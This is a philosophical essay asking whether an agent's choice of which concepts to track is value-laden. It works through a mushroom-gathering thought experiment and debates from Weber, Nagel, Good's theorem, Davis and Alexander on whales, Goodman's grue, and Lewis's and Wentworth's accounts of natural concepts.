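# Whether the Choice of Concepts an Agent Tracks Carries Normative Weight

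## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Any agent that models the world treats some things as the same and others as different. A concept is a way of sorting things that an agent uses to represent them, predict them and decide what to do about them. Philosophers disagree about whether the choice of concepts carries normative weight, meaning that some standard can make one choice better or worse, right or wrong. Some think the choice is neutral, and that values come in only when the agent cares about what it has sorted. Others think that an agent who has chosen which things to tell apart has already made a value judgement, or at least done something that can be evaluated. The dispute comes up in the philosophy of science, metaphysics, decision theory and conceptual ethics (the study of which concepts we should use, and why), mostly under different terms in each field.

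Which concepts an agent tracks is a different matter from whether its beliefs are true. In *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) points out that people can judge truly and on good grounds and still be criticized for the terms in which they think. He compares this to a computer, where one can find the machine misapplying its rules or object to the rules themselves. Objecting to a concept is something like objecting to the rules, since a concept makes its users responsive to certain considerations, and one may ask why they should respond to those and not to others.

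### Three people in a wood

Mushrooms differ in more ways than anyone could list. Two of these are whether a mushroom is poisonous and whether it yields a dye. Suppose that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. A cook, a poisoner and a dyer gather mushrooms in the same wood, and each has a working model with room for only one distinction, meaning a difference that the model registers. The cook tracks whether a mushroom is poisonous because she wants to serve the safe ones. The poisoner tracks the same distinction and picks the poisonous ones. The dyer tracks whether a mushroom yields dye.

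To track a concept is to keep it in one's working model and update on it. When the cook notices a ring around the stem, she revises her estimate of whether the mushroom is poisonous and changes what she puts in her basket. The dyer may see the same ring, but he doesn't update his model unless the ring bears on dye.

The limit of one distinction is artificial, but it stands in for the limits on memory, attention and training that every real agent has. Queloz explains our sensitivity to some features and not others by a combination of concerns, limited capacities and circumstances, and the example includes all three. The cook could keep both distinctions if she had more capacity, and she would have no use for her current one in a wood where nothing poisonous grew. The fact that a mushroom is poisonous is therefore not enough by itself to give someone the concept of poison.

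The concept also does not make the mushroom poisonous. Queloz separates two kinds of dependence. Someone who lacks a concept cannot understand the reasons it brings into view, but it does not follow that the things it picks out depend on it to exist. His example is a dinosaur that stumbled in a funny way with no human there to laugh. If the dyer eats from his own basket, he runs the same risk as anyone else. The choice is about which real differences to track.

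### Partitions and reductions

A partition divides all possible cases into groups that do not overlap. The two properties together divide the mushrooms into four groups: poisonous with dye, poisonous without, safe with dye, and safe without. The cook's and the dyer's partitions each have only two groups. A finer partition splits the groups of a coarser one, so the four-group partition is finer than either. Neither the cook's nor the dyer's is finer than the other, because each group in one contains mushrooms from both groups in the other.

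Formal work on belief uses the same device. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, discuss accounts on which an agent believes something only relative to a question, where a question is a partition of the ways the world could be into groups. On the version they take from Seth Yalcin, the partition represents how finely the agent distinguishes possibilities, and finer partitions take more bits to encode. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, rounded up.

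Kipper and colleagues object that encoding is only part of what tracking a distinction requires. Whether a chess position contains a forced checkmate takes one bit to encode, while the position itself takes about 133. Yet a competent player can take in the position at a glance and may never work out whether it contains a forced checkmate. "Room for one distinction" therefore also ignores the fact that some two-way distinctions are much harder to track than others.

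People also speak of reducing things, in two senses. The first is merging cases that could be told apart, as the cook does when she puts dye-yielding and plain mushrooms in the same pot, provided that they are safe. She may still think the difference is real, and even important, but she doesn't track it. The second is treating one thing as nothing more than another, as when a doctor takes obesity to be a body-mass index above 30. Suppose the cook came to hold that being poisonous is simply blackening a silver spoon. She would still sort mushrooms into two groups, so she would not have deliberately merged any that she used to separate. But some mushrooms might now be in the wrong group, and she would have no way of saying so, since on her new understanding the spoon test cannot be wrong. Unlike merging, this kind of reduction can change what the detail is about without reducing the amount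 of it.

### Forming, tracking and asserting

The dyer may know what "poisonous" means, and with a book in hand he could probably sort a basket. He is able to form the concept but does not track it. This ability is close to what Michael Deigan (2022), in *Bad Concepts, Bilateral Contents*, means by a concept, which is an ability to grasp certain contents. Someone who has "red" and "table", for example, can grasp the thought that there is a red table. Queloz describes possession more fully, as bringing abilities to distinguish, classify and infer. We credit people with the concept red because they can recognise red in different lights, tell it from other colours and conclude that what is red is not green. People can master a concept to different degrees, as a toxicologist has a better command of "poisonous" than the cook.

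Queloz also distinguishes engaged from disengaged use of a concept. Engaged use means living by the concept, with one's feelings and decisions responsive to the reasons it supplies. Disengaged use means thinking intelligently with the concept without living by it, as an outsider to Judaism can do after learning what the Shabbat is and how it figures in the lives of those who keep it. Someone who does neither is a non-user. Tracking is close to engaged use but requires less, since the poisoner tracks toxicity as attentively as the cook does without sharing her attitude to it.

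Asserting something with a concept is a further step. An assertion such as "This one is poisonous" is true or false, and we ask the speaker for evidence. A poisoner can track toxicity without asserting anything about it, while a shop assistant who reads "not for eating" off a label asserts something about mushrooms without tracking anything. Someone can also have a concept and attend to it without forming a belief to assert. Kipper and colleagues imagine a man who knows that the security code on his bank card is 107, has the concept of a prime number, and is considering whether the code is prime, but still does not believe that it is.

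These three are open to different kinds of criticism. The cook's decision to track poison and ignore dye is neither true nor false, so it can't be criticised as false the way an assertion can, and any argument for or against it needs a standard other than truth. An argument that everyone ought to be *able* to form a concept does not show that everyone ought to track it.

### Practical, epistemic and moral weight

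One such standard is practical, namely whether tracking the concept helps the agent do what it is trying to do. By this standard, the poisoner and the dyer have chosen well. If the cook and the dyer swapped distinctions, both would have chosen badly, even though they would still sort every mushroom correctly.

Epistemic standards serve knowledge. A gatherer who divides mushrooms into those picked on a Tuesday and all the others may apply the concept without error, but it supports no further conclusions about the mushrooms, so it is a poor tool for understanding them. Deigan discusses a stranger defect, using Kevin Scharp's invented word "rable", which applies to anything that is a table and fails to apply to anything that is red. Someone who uses the word must say that a red table both is and isn't a rable. The trouble here seems to lie in the concept, but Deigan finds it puzzling why this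 kind of inconsistency should count as a defect.

The assessment may change again when the standard is moral. The poisoner's choice of concept is excellent for his purpose and perfectly good as knowledge, but it is part of a plan to kill someone. It is disputed whether the choice of concept is itself morally wrong or only the plan is. Deigan points out that having a concept may lead to something terrible, but so may having a true and well-supported belief, and we do not call the belief defective for that reason. "It was bad that he tracked this" is a different claim from "this is a bad concept", and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

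Philosophers of science draw a related distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. Elliott and Korf (2024), in *Values in Science*, trace it to Thomas Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as the marks of a good theory, and to Ernan McMullin, who separated values of this sort from political, social and religious ones. The value-free ideal, the norm that non-epistemic values should play no part in justifying scientific claims, depends on this distinction. Elliott and Korf report that Eric Winsberg would instead reserve "value" for preferences over outcomes, which excludes accuracy and the rest of Kuhn's list. On his usage, someone who chose concepts purely for their explanatory power would not be relying on values.

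### Four senses of "value-laden"

Philosophers usually call a choice value-laden when it involves non-epistemic values, but "involves" is vague. *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* (2025), by the philosopher of science Zina Ward, separates four relations the word might cover, building on a classification from her earlier paper *On "Value-Laden" Science* (2021). The choice considered here is which distinction to keep.

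Values can *motivate* the choice of concepts. The cook keeps the distinction between poisonous and safe food because she wants her guests to live. The poisoner's choice is also value-laden in this sense if a preference for murder counts as a value, as it would under Winsberg's definition.

Values can *justify* the choice, but according to Ward, a value does so only if it really counts in favour of the choice. Suppose the cook's apprentice learns to recognise poisonous mushrooms only to impress the cook. The guests' health justifies his choice but doesn't motivate it. The poisoner's wish motivates his choice but, on most moral views, doesn't justify it.

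Values can *cause* a choice of concepts, sometimes without the person choosing being aware of them. Suppose a boy inherits a field guide that sorts mushrooms only by the colour of dye they give, because the guild that compiled it prized the cloth trade. He sorts by dye because he has no other guide, and he has never thought about cloth. Ward's real example is a policy that the US National Institutes of Health adopted in 2015 out of concern that biomedical research had long left out female organisms. The policy encouraged researchers to break down their data by sex, and it has since shaped the choices of scientists who may know nothing of that concern.

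Finally, the choice can *affect* something of value. The dyer gives his leftover mushrooms to a neighbour for soup. He cannot tell which of them might kill her, so her life depends on a choice he made with only colour in mind.

One attitude can fill several of these roles. The cook's care for her guests is a motive, a cause, and perhaps a justification, which is why Elliott and Korf warn against equating what values are with what they do.

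The difference between the senses is clearest when nobody deliberates. Both ways of sorting the mushrooms are accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Philosophers often conclude that non-epistemic values must fill gaps like this. A common reply is that one could always toss a coin. Suppose a gatherer with no plans does so, and sorts by poison if it lands heads and by dye if it lands tails. If anyone is going to eat from her basket, her choice still affects something of value. But it need not be value-laden in the motivational sense, because even if impatience led her to toss the coin, no non-epistemic value need have moved her towards one distinction over the other.

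The other two senses are harder to judge. P. D. Magnus, whom Ward quotes, objects that our values influence the decision to toss. That would save the causal claim if values always influence such a decision, which Ward leaves open. She thinks the coin does avoid any appeal to values as justification, but only because a person who tosses a coin has given up on justifying the result. So one philosopher can say that the gatherer's choice of concept was value-laden and another can deny it, and both can be right if they mean different senses.

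### Five positions

Some of the main positions on concept choice are compatible because they concern different kinds of weight. For example, someone could accept that goals give concept choice practical weight while denying that it has any moral weight of its own.

1. According to the separation view, concepts are neutral ways of sorting, and values enter only when an agent cares about what they pick out.
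2. According to a view from metaphysics, the world has a structure of its own, and concepts are better the more closely they match it, whatever anyone happens to want.
3. According to a view from decision theory, tracking is costly, and an agent's goals therefore determine which distinctions are worth keeping.
4. According to a view from the philosophy of science, researchers choose and define their categories partly in the light of non-epistemic values.
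5. According to a view from the ethics of concepts, using a concept can be morally better or worse, even if its users believe nothing false.

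## The case that concepts are neutral and only caring about them is not

A cook and a poisoner both sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, though one wants to keep the guests safe and the other wants to harm them. Defenders of the separation view think that concepts generally work like this, and that an agent could reverse its values without changing any of its categories.

### Opposed values, one concept

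Suppose the poisoner writes a field guide and checks it carefully, because a mistake could make a poisoning fail. The cook could use the same guide as it stands. If "poisonous" had disapproval as part of its meaning, the two would mean different things by it, and she would have to translate his entries before relying on them. In fact she only has to choose the items he would reject.

Max Weber (1917), in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, discusses a similar case, in which a prominent jurist said he would not accept an anarchist as a teacher of law because anarchists deny that law is valid at all. Weber replied that an anarchist could be a good legal scholar, and might notice problems in legal theory that people who take law for granted miss. He added that jurists don't have to prove that law is valuable, any more than physicians have to prove that prolonging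 life is always desirable.

These examples show that a person can master a concept without taking the usual side, but not that concepts have nothing to do with what people care about. The cook and the poisoner both think it matters what kills a human being. Zack Davis, a blogger who writes about language and probability, points out that a mind studying chemistry with no interest in humans would have no particular reason to group cyanide with hemlock. The group depends on the details of human biochemistry. Even a list of poisons for dogs would differ, since the theobromine in chocolate can kill a dog but does people no harm in ordinary amounts. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls categories of this kind unnatural. So defenders of the separation view still have to explain how caring about something can lead people to a concept without becoming part of it.

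### Relevance and approval

Weber's explanation depends on his restricting the term "value judgement" to practical evaluations, in which someone finds a state of affairs satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Critics had told him that a scholar who selects a subject has already evaluated it, and he treated this as a misunderstanding.

Weber still thought that scholars rely on values to choose what to study. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), he argues that reality contains far more than anyone could study, and that a small part of it becomes worth knowing in detail only because it bears on what we value. He calls this value-relevance (*Wertbeziehung*), an idea he took from his friend Heinrich Rickert, according to the encyclopedia article *Social Science, Value Free*. Poison has value-relevance for both the cook and the poisoner, since it bears on whether the guests live.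 They make a value judgement only when they welcome or regret a death.

The American philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defends the same separation in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961). He accepts for the sake of argument that social scientists study only what bears on their values, and asks why this should matter more for them than for anyone else. A physiologist studies how the body keeps its temperature constant, just as an economist studies what keeps a free market going. Nonhuman inquirers might not care about either topic, or about the tides and the planets. These differences in interest do not affect whether the physiologist has weighed her evidence properly.

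Nagel also thinks that people use "value judgement" for two different things. In a characterising judgement, someone estimates how far a recognised condition is present in a given case. In an appraising judgement, someone approves or disapproves. His example is anaemia. An anaemic animal has too few red blood cells, but the normal number varies with age and altitude, so an investigator has to use judgement to decide whether an animal is anaemic. If she then deplores its condition, she has made an appraising judgement as well. She can establish that the animal is anaemic and feel nothing about it, but she can't consistently deplore its anaemia unless she can separately establish that it is anaemic. The separation view needs this asymmetry because it puts the concept first and the caring afterwards.

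Nagel admits that people who call an act cruel usually characterise and appraise it at the same time, but he sees no reason why they could not separate the two judgements in principle, even for a thick concept like cruelty. Physicists do something similar when they call a pump inefficient.

The distinction between characterising and appraising judgements works best when the concept being applied already exists. Somebody first had to decide that a shortage of red blood cells deserved a name. That decision wasn't a characterising judgement, since there was not yet a recognised condition to look for, and it wasn't obviously an appraising one either. Nagel would presumably treat it as the selection of a problem, like the physiologist's interest in body temperature. He argues that every science selects its problems and can still be objective about its results, but this doesn't show that all selections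 are equally good. In Ward's terms, Weber and Nagel can both allow that values motivate the choice of concepts. They deny only that choosing a concept amounts to approving or disapproving of what it picks out.

Hammersley (2017) reports that most scholars now reject Weber's value neutrality, and argues that they do so mainly because they misunderstand it. Some of the confusion may arise because several doctrines share the name. Franco (2024) describes one, common among mid-twentieth-century philosophers such as Nagel, on which scientific statements give no deductive or inductive grounds for value judgements. That doctrine concerns what follows from a claim. The poisoner illustrates it, since he accepts every fact in the field guide without concluding that he shouldn't poison the guests. But someone could hold that doctrine and still think that values had shaped the guide's vocabulary.

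### Why free information cannot hurt

Expected utility theory separates what an agent believes from what it wants. Probabilities represent how likely the agent thinks each state of the world is, and utilities represent how much it wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The cook and the poisoner could assign the same probability to every state while differing in how much they want each outcome.

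In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good used this framework to prove that, under certain conditions, an agent never lowers its expected utility by collecting free information before it acts. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) finds a forerunner of his argument in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931. Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had proved much the same thing in a note published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*.

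Suppose that one mushroom in ten is poisonous. The cook assigns 1 to serving a safe mushroom, −20 to serving a poisonous one and 0 to throwing a mushroom away. If she knows nothing more, serving a mushroom has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so she throws it away. With a free and reliable guide, she would serve the mushroom nine times in ten and throw it away otherwise, for an expected utility of 0.9. The poisoner assigns 5 to taking a poisonous mushroom, −1 to taking a safe one and 0 to leaving it. Without the guide, he leaves the mushroom, because taking it has an expected utility of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. With the guide, his expected utility is 0.5. Both gain from the same information, though they use it in opposite ways. A guide that covered only dye would not change what either of them does, so its value to them would be zero.

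The general proof is short. An agent must choose among the acts A₁, …, Aₙ, and may first learn which of the answers E₁, …, Eₘ to some question is true. Let A* be the act that looks best now. The two options are worth:

- choosing now: EU(A*)
- learning first: the sum over k of P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

The agent can still do A* whatever the answer is, so its best act given Eₖ is worth at least as much as A* given Eₖ. The probability-weighted average of A*'s value across the answers is EU(A*). Learning first is therefore worth at least as much as choosing now, and strictly more if some answer with nonzero probability would make another act better than A*.

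The proof assumes that looking does not use up any money, time, attention or anything else the agent minds losing. The agent must also expect to conditionalise, meaning that its new probability for each state will be its old probability given what it has learned, and to go on maximising expected utility. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to agents who learn things with less than certainty. Finally, looking must not change anything on which the success of the available acts depends. In practice this often means that no other agent reacts. For example, the poisoner would have done better not to open a book on toxicology if a guest sees him reading it and cancels dinner. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion clearly false when it is stated without such restrictions.

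Good's theorem is about evidence, but it extends easily to concepts. Someone who knows which of the four groups a mushroom belongs to (poisonous or safe, with dye or without) also knows whether it is poisonous, and can ignore the rest. So if tracking the finer partition, or any further refinement of it, takes no time or effort, it can't lower her expected utility. An agent with no limits, whom nobody was watching, could therefore track every distinction it was able to form and express its values only through its utility function.

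Such an agent would never have to choose concepts, so no standard for choosing them would apply to it. A reader of *Blegg Mode*, a short story by Davis about a factory worker who sorts objects into two bins, came close to this conclusion. The reader said the worker should estimate the utility of each bin, given everything she has observed about the object, and use the bin with the higher estimate. Any categories are at best "helpful heuristics", the reader wrote, and have no deep philosophical significance.

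### What to predict, and where the boundary falls

Davis thinks categories matter more than that for real agents, who can't consult everything they know each time they see an object. People group things to infer what they haven't observed from what they have. On his view, an agent's values come in when it decides which features to predict and how much it minds different errors. After that, the best boundary depends on how the features actually go together, which the agent has to find out rather than choose.

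Davis gives the example of an agent estimating a number that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. The agent may ask whether the number is odd or even, or whether it is above or below 4.5. Either question rules out half of the possibilities and so yields exactly one bit of information. Davis compares the questions by expected squared error, the average squared difference between the guess and the number. With no information this is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd reduces it only to 5, while learning which half the number is in reduces it to 1.25. So the division into halves is better for anyone who wants to know roughly how big the number is.

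Someone who has to arrange the same number of dancers in pairs would prefer the categories odd and even. Davis accepts that categories depend on values in this way, and he later says that his example depends entirely on the choice of size rather than parity as the feature. But he thinks that once the agent has decided what it wants to predict, it can't improve a category by wanting it to be different.

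Davis therefore distinguishes valuing a model for its predictions from valuing features of the model itself. A mapmaker may leave all mountains off a political map because its users want to see borders. If she leaves only Everest off a map of mountains because her sister died there, she has a preference about the map. Similarly, someone may decline to class a pill as poison because she expects it to do people no harm, or because the manufacturer might sue, though the risk of a lawsuit gives her no information about the pill.

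Davis works through a longer example about a sorting machine. Most objects on a conveyor belt are either blue, egg-shaped and rich in vanadium, or red, cube-shaped and without any. The machine labels each object for the rest of the factory. Labels that follow these two clusters reduce the expected squared error about an object's features from 13.63 to 1.38. But the programmer owns a share in the supplier, which earns $2 for each object labeled a blue egg and $1 for each labeled a red cube. If the programmer shifts the boundary so that some red cubes count as blue eggs, the error rises to 4.12, and on Davis's figures the supplier's average income per object rises from $1.44 to about $1.56. The shifted boundary can be better for someone who wants money as well as accuracy.

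Davis calls this deception rather than irrationality, because the programmer profits from other people's worse predictions. It is self-deception when the person who moved the boundary is also the one whose predictions get worse. A man who redefines "funny" to include his own jokes may feel better, but he gets no more laughs, and he has made it harder to notice that he needs practice.

### Whether whales are fish

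Davis was arguing against a popular essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014). Alexander imagines King Solomon grouping whales with fish. A modern biologist would object, but Solomon has one ministry for sea creatures and another for land animals, and a ministry of mammals would be no use to him. Alexander thinks that categorising things differently is not a mistake. He compares categories to national borders, which people draw for various purposes and which are not true or false. The essay leads up to the question of how to classify transgender people, and Alexander thinks kindness is a good reason to go by the gender they identify with. The later exchange is heated largely because of that question.

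In his first reply, in 2019, Davis grants much of this. Ancient sailors had a good concept that covered salmon, sharks and dolphins. Dolphins have evolved fins and streamlined bodies like those of fish, so a sailor who heard that an unfamiliar animal belonged to the group could predict its shape. Dolphins resemble fish in some features and other mammals in others, and one can use both groups without contradiction. But someone who inferred that dolphins probably lay eggs because 97 per cent of known fish species do would be wrong.

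Davis objects to the further claim that someone can call dolphins fish and still predict as well as a biologist. Suppose that one kind of thing has typical measurements of 1, 2 and 3, that another has 2, 4 and 6, and that both are equally common. An agent that merges them under one name then meets an object whose first measurement is 2. If it relies on the merged concept, it will predict the averages, 3 and 4.5, for the other two measurements. If it predicts 4 and 6, it is still tracking the old distinction and has only changed the name. Similarly, a person who calls a dolphin a fish but expects it to breathe air and suckle its young has kept the concept of a mammal.

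If Davis is right, much of the whale dispute is about words, which would explain why competent people have kept disagreeing even though they agree on the facts about whales. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom Davis quotes in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, claimed in a later exchange that "fish" naturally covers all swimming creatures, including dolphins, and that pedants had shamed people out of the older usage. The philosopher John Dupré, in The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, also thinks people gave up the old classification for bad reasons, but he doubts that either usage could be shown to be wrong. On his account, whales used to be fish and now are not, because almost all educated people are confident that they are not.

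Alexander and Davis disagree about whether one may move a category's boundary for the sake of something other than better predictions. Alexander does not claim that every category serves a given purpose equally well, nor does Davis claim that there is only one good category. In his second reply, in 2021, Davis argues that the comparison with borders fails on this point. The United States' purchase of Alaska changed which government controlled the land, but moving a category's boundary changes the predictions of listeners who don't know it has moved, and makes those predictions worse if the new boundary fits the features less well.

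Davis argues that adopting a worse category is functionally no different from reserving the right to lie some of the time. He compares two versions of a sale in which a dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. In one version, the dealer is lying, in a market where everyone knows that a third of the bars sold as gold are silver. In the other, he uses "gold" for gold bars and for silver bars with odd serial numbers, and the buyer knows it. In both versions, the buyer gets the same metal and the same receipt, and forms the same expectations on reading it.

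One commenter replied that a speaker who announces the new boundary deceives nobody, because listeners can adjust their inferences. Davis answered that, by that reasoning, lying would not be deceptive where people expect it. Another commenter doubted that the two cases are equivalent in general. If a friend announces that "book" will now also cover vegan chocolate bars, people will sometimes be unsure which of the two her present is. They would have much less idea what it is if she announced that the word would cover a few random other things.

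A third commenter imagined a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire, and asked whether it could count as a fireplace. Davis thought its defenders should argue that the experience of a fire is what matters, not that the device's maker is a friend who would be sad if it didn't count. The commenter asked what would be wrong with calling it a fireplace if people knew exactly what it did and were happy to buy it under that name out of sympathy. Nobody would be deceived, and the name would help them do what they wanted.

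The commenters seem to be right about deception, but Davis can still claim that a worse boundary loses information, as in his example of job titles. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand one. An applicant can then tell from the title whether the pay is high or low, which amounts to 0.918 bits of information. Now employers give half of the badly paid jobs a grand title. Even if everyone knows about the practice and no one is deceived, the title now provides only about 0.25 bits about pay.

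Whether the loss is justified depends on what people gain from it. Davis concedes this about campaigners who want to call poor substitutes "meat" so that fewer animals suffer. He says he can't prove them wrong and claims only that they will lose accuracy. This doesn't refute the separation view, because adopting a public word is an act whose consequences an agent can weigh like those of any other. But it does mean that people sometimes have honest reasons to care about a category that have nothing to do with what it helps them predict.

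### Agents with limits

Davis agreed with the reader that the worker in his story could manage without categories, but replied that he had been thinking about how agents with limited computing power should build their heuristics. Even in the small conveyor belt example, a full probability table has 128 entries, while a model that uses categories needs 57 numbers, and the table grows exponentially with the number of features. Wheeler writes that a standard Bayesian response to apparent exceptions to Good's theorem is to look for a hidden drawback to learning. Once that drawback is identified, the agent has to weigh the quality of its decision against what it takes to make it.

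The cook with room for one distinction can't track them all and decide later which ones matter to her. On the numbers above, tracking poison is worth 0.9 to her for each mushroom and tracking dye is worth nothing, and she needs her utilities to work that out. Defenders of the separation view have to concede this for every agent with limits, so some of such an agent's caring must come before its choice of concepts. They can still reply, with Weber, that she has merely found poison relevant, and that the same kind of calculation leads the poisoner to track it too.

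## The case that the world settles which concepts are better

Davis lets an agent's values decide which features it tries to predict and leaves the rest to the data. Some metaphysicians think the world settles more than this. In their view, the world has its own structure, which some concepts match and others do not, and an agent whose concepts do not match it represents the world badly even if all its beliefs are true. This standard is epistemic, so if they are right, one could fault both the cook and the poisoner for their concepts without asking what either wants.

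### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* defines something as grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. If t is in the future, every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. Someone who uses "green" to reason from past emeralds to future ones expects the first emerald found after t to be green. Someone who uses "grue" expects it to be grue, which for an emerald first seen after t means blue. The two have seen the same stones and believe nothing false about them, yet they make conflicting predictions.

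Call a mushroom "poisafe" if it is poisonous and picked before t, or safe and not picked before t. Every death cap picked so far has been poisonous, and therefore poisafe. A cook who expects death caps to keep being poisafe will conclude that the first one she picks after t is safe and serve it, which could kill someone.

Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself show that it is a bad word. Suppose some people grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and observed before t, or green and not observed before t. They would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before t, or bleen and not observed before t", so for them the definition of "green" would mention a date.

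According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that we can't learn by induction unless we distinguish projectible predicates, which we may extend from examined cases to new ones, from the rest. Goodman based this distinction on our habits. People have projected "green" many times and "grue" never, so "green" is entrenched. This answer fits Goodman's broader view, which the metaphysician Theodore Sider describes in *Symposia on Writing the Book of the World* (2013). Goodman denied that there is a "ready-made world", and on his view physicists who replaced "charge" and "mass" with made-up words would be doing nothing wrong.

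### Natural properties

David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), located the difference between green and grue in the properties themselves. One reason to want such a difference is that if every set of things has a property that all and only its members share, then any two things have uncountably many properties in common. Alejandro Pérez Carballo, in *Conceptual Evaluation*, points out that a stapler and a raccoon would then be as alike as two peas in a pod. Lewis avoided this by singling out a small class of natural properties, which account for real resemblances and for the causal powers of things.

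He thought that a few properties are perfectly natural, just enough to describe everything completely and without redundancy. Most of the examples that *What If Reality Has No Architecture?* quotes from him come from physics, such as the charges and masses of particles. Being metallic is natural to a lesser degree. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Those who use the notion think this would be true even if intelligent life had never existed.

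Lewis suggested that one property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of the perfectly natural properties is shorter and simpler. This would break the symmetry between "green" and "grue", because speakers could no longer choose which words to start from. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider worries that both may have only infinitely long definitions in these terms. They would then be equally natural, although they are the pair the theory most needs to separate.

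A ranking of properties settles which concepts to use only with a further claim, which Sider made in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011). He argued that a thinker whose concepts miss the world's joints is failing at something even if all her beliefs are true. According to Pérez Carballo, Sider claimed without argument that believing in joint-carving terms is as much a built-in aim of forming beliefs as truth is. Pérez Carballo also cites Allan Hazlett's objection that few if any of the usual arguments about truth carry over to joint-carving.

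Eli Hirsch had already asked in *Dividing Reality* (1993) what could be wrong with dividing up the world in strange ways if one says nothing false. Imagine a village near the wood where nobody has a word for "poisonous". The villagers have a word for mushrooms that yield dye, and they call a mushroom "matched" if it is both poisonous and yields dye, or if it is neither. They can state every fact that the cook can, since a mushroom is poisonous if it is matched and yields dye, or if it is unmatched and doesn't. Their words even sort mushrooms into the same four groups as the cook's. The cook would find it a nuisance to talk like this, but that is a practical complaint, and someone with unusual purposes might find it convenient. Sider's view requires that the villagers be worse off as thinkers.

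### Clusters and their causes

Richard Boyd's account of kinds better explains how good concepts help us gain knowledge. Pérez Carballo illustrates it with metals, which tend to conduct heat and electricity, to bend and stretch without breaking, and to shine. These properties occur together because of an underlying mechanism involving free electrons, so anyone who has the concept of a metal can study a few samples and draw conclusions about the rest. When a concept picks out a cluster like this, the cluster's causes explain why the concept is worth having, whereas no comparable causes unify the mushrooms that somebody picked on a Tuesday.

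The cook's concept "poisonous" does not do very well by this standard. The death cap is a good Boyd kind, because its greenish cap, white gills, ringed stem and deadly toxins all come from the same inheritance. But "poisonous" also covers webcaps, whose toxin attacks the kidneys, while the death cap's toxins mainly destroy the liver. It covers many other species too, which have little in common except that they harm people. The cook would understand fungi better if she tracked the separate kinds, but if she can track only one distinction and wants to keep her guests alive, she should keep "poisonous". So for the same person, one concept can be better by an epistemic standard and another by a practical one.

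Boyd's standard also differs from Lewis's. Pérez Carballo notes that human activity can keep a cluster of properties together too. A concept of such a cluster may support good predictions, but it is hard to see how the property it picks out could be natural in Lewis's sense, since it depends on people's interests at the time. If so, concepts can be good for knowledge without matching a structure that existed before anyone thought about it.

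### A statistical version

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has proposed a statistical account of natural concepts that doesn't start from a list of privileged properties. He takes a natural concept to be the smallest summary that, once known, leaves separate parts of the world independent of one another. Someone who knows nothing about trees can learn a lot about other trees by examining one. Once she knows what trees are generally like, she learns nothing more about the others from the remaining details of that one. The concept of a tree refers to that general information.

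A small example shows how this works. Suppose that each clearing in the wood contains just one of two varieties of mushroom, A or B, and that the varieties are equally common. In an A clearing each mushroom has a 0.9 chance of being poisonous, in a B clearing it has a 0.1 chance, and within a clearing the mushrooms vary independently. A gatherer who doesn't know the variety gives each mushroom a probability of 0.5 of being poisonous. She tests one and finds that it is. The probability that she is in an A clearing rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next mushroom is poisonous rises to

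0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

So the mushrooms carry information about each other. But if she already knows that the clearing is variety A, the test leaves the probability for the next mushroom at 0.9. The variety is the summary Wentworth has in mind.

Other summaries do worse than the variety. The variety together with the number of beetles in the clearing would also make the mushrooms independent, but the beetles add nothing. With a concept built like "grue", a clearing is "C" if it is of variety A and she visits on an odd date, or of variety B and she visits on an even one. If odd and even dates are equally likely and she has lost track of the calendar, then after learning that the clearing is C she still gives 0.5 to variety A, and one poisonous mushroom still moves her from 0.5 to 0.82. Learning the date as well would make the mushrooms independent, but she would then need two bits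 of information instead of the one bit needed to specify the variety.

A similar thought partly answers Hirsch. One mushroom in ten is poisonous, and poisonous mushrooms are as likely as others to yield dye, so the cook's two words pick out independent features. The villagers' words don't, because a mushroom that yields dye is matched one time in ten and a mushroom that doesn't is matched nine times in ten. The villagers have to keep track of a correlation that the cook can ignore. But this answer depends on the proportion of mushrooms that are poisonous. If it were exactly half, "matched" would also be independent of dye, and the villagers' way of talking would still seem just as odd.

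Wentworth's proposal matters for the separation view because Davis holds that values enter at the choice of features. Wentworth replied, in effect, that no features exist in advance to choose from. An agent looking at camera pixels would search for summaries that make parts of the picture independent, then for summaries of those summaries, and so on up to trees. If so, values play a much smaller part at the start than Davis thought. Wentworth also conjectures that natural concepts are discrete, so that no slightly different summary would work equally well. That would help explain how people who have seen different trees come to mean the same thing by "tree", though experiments would have to show whether agents converge this way.

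But a summary makes things independent only relative to some set of probabilities. An agent who thought emeralds were very likely grue would find "grue" the neater summary, and no observation made before t would count against her. Frequencies across the whole history of the world would settle the question, but nobody has those yet. So Wentworth's account can rank concepts for someone who already has sensible expectations, but it doesn't solve Goodman's puzzle about which expectations are sensible.

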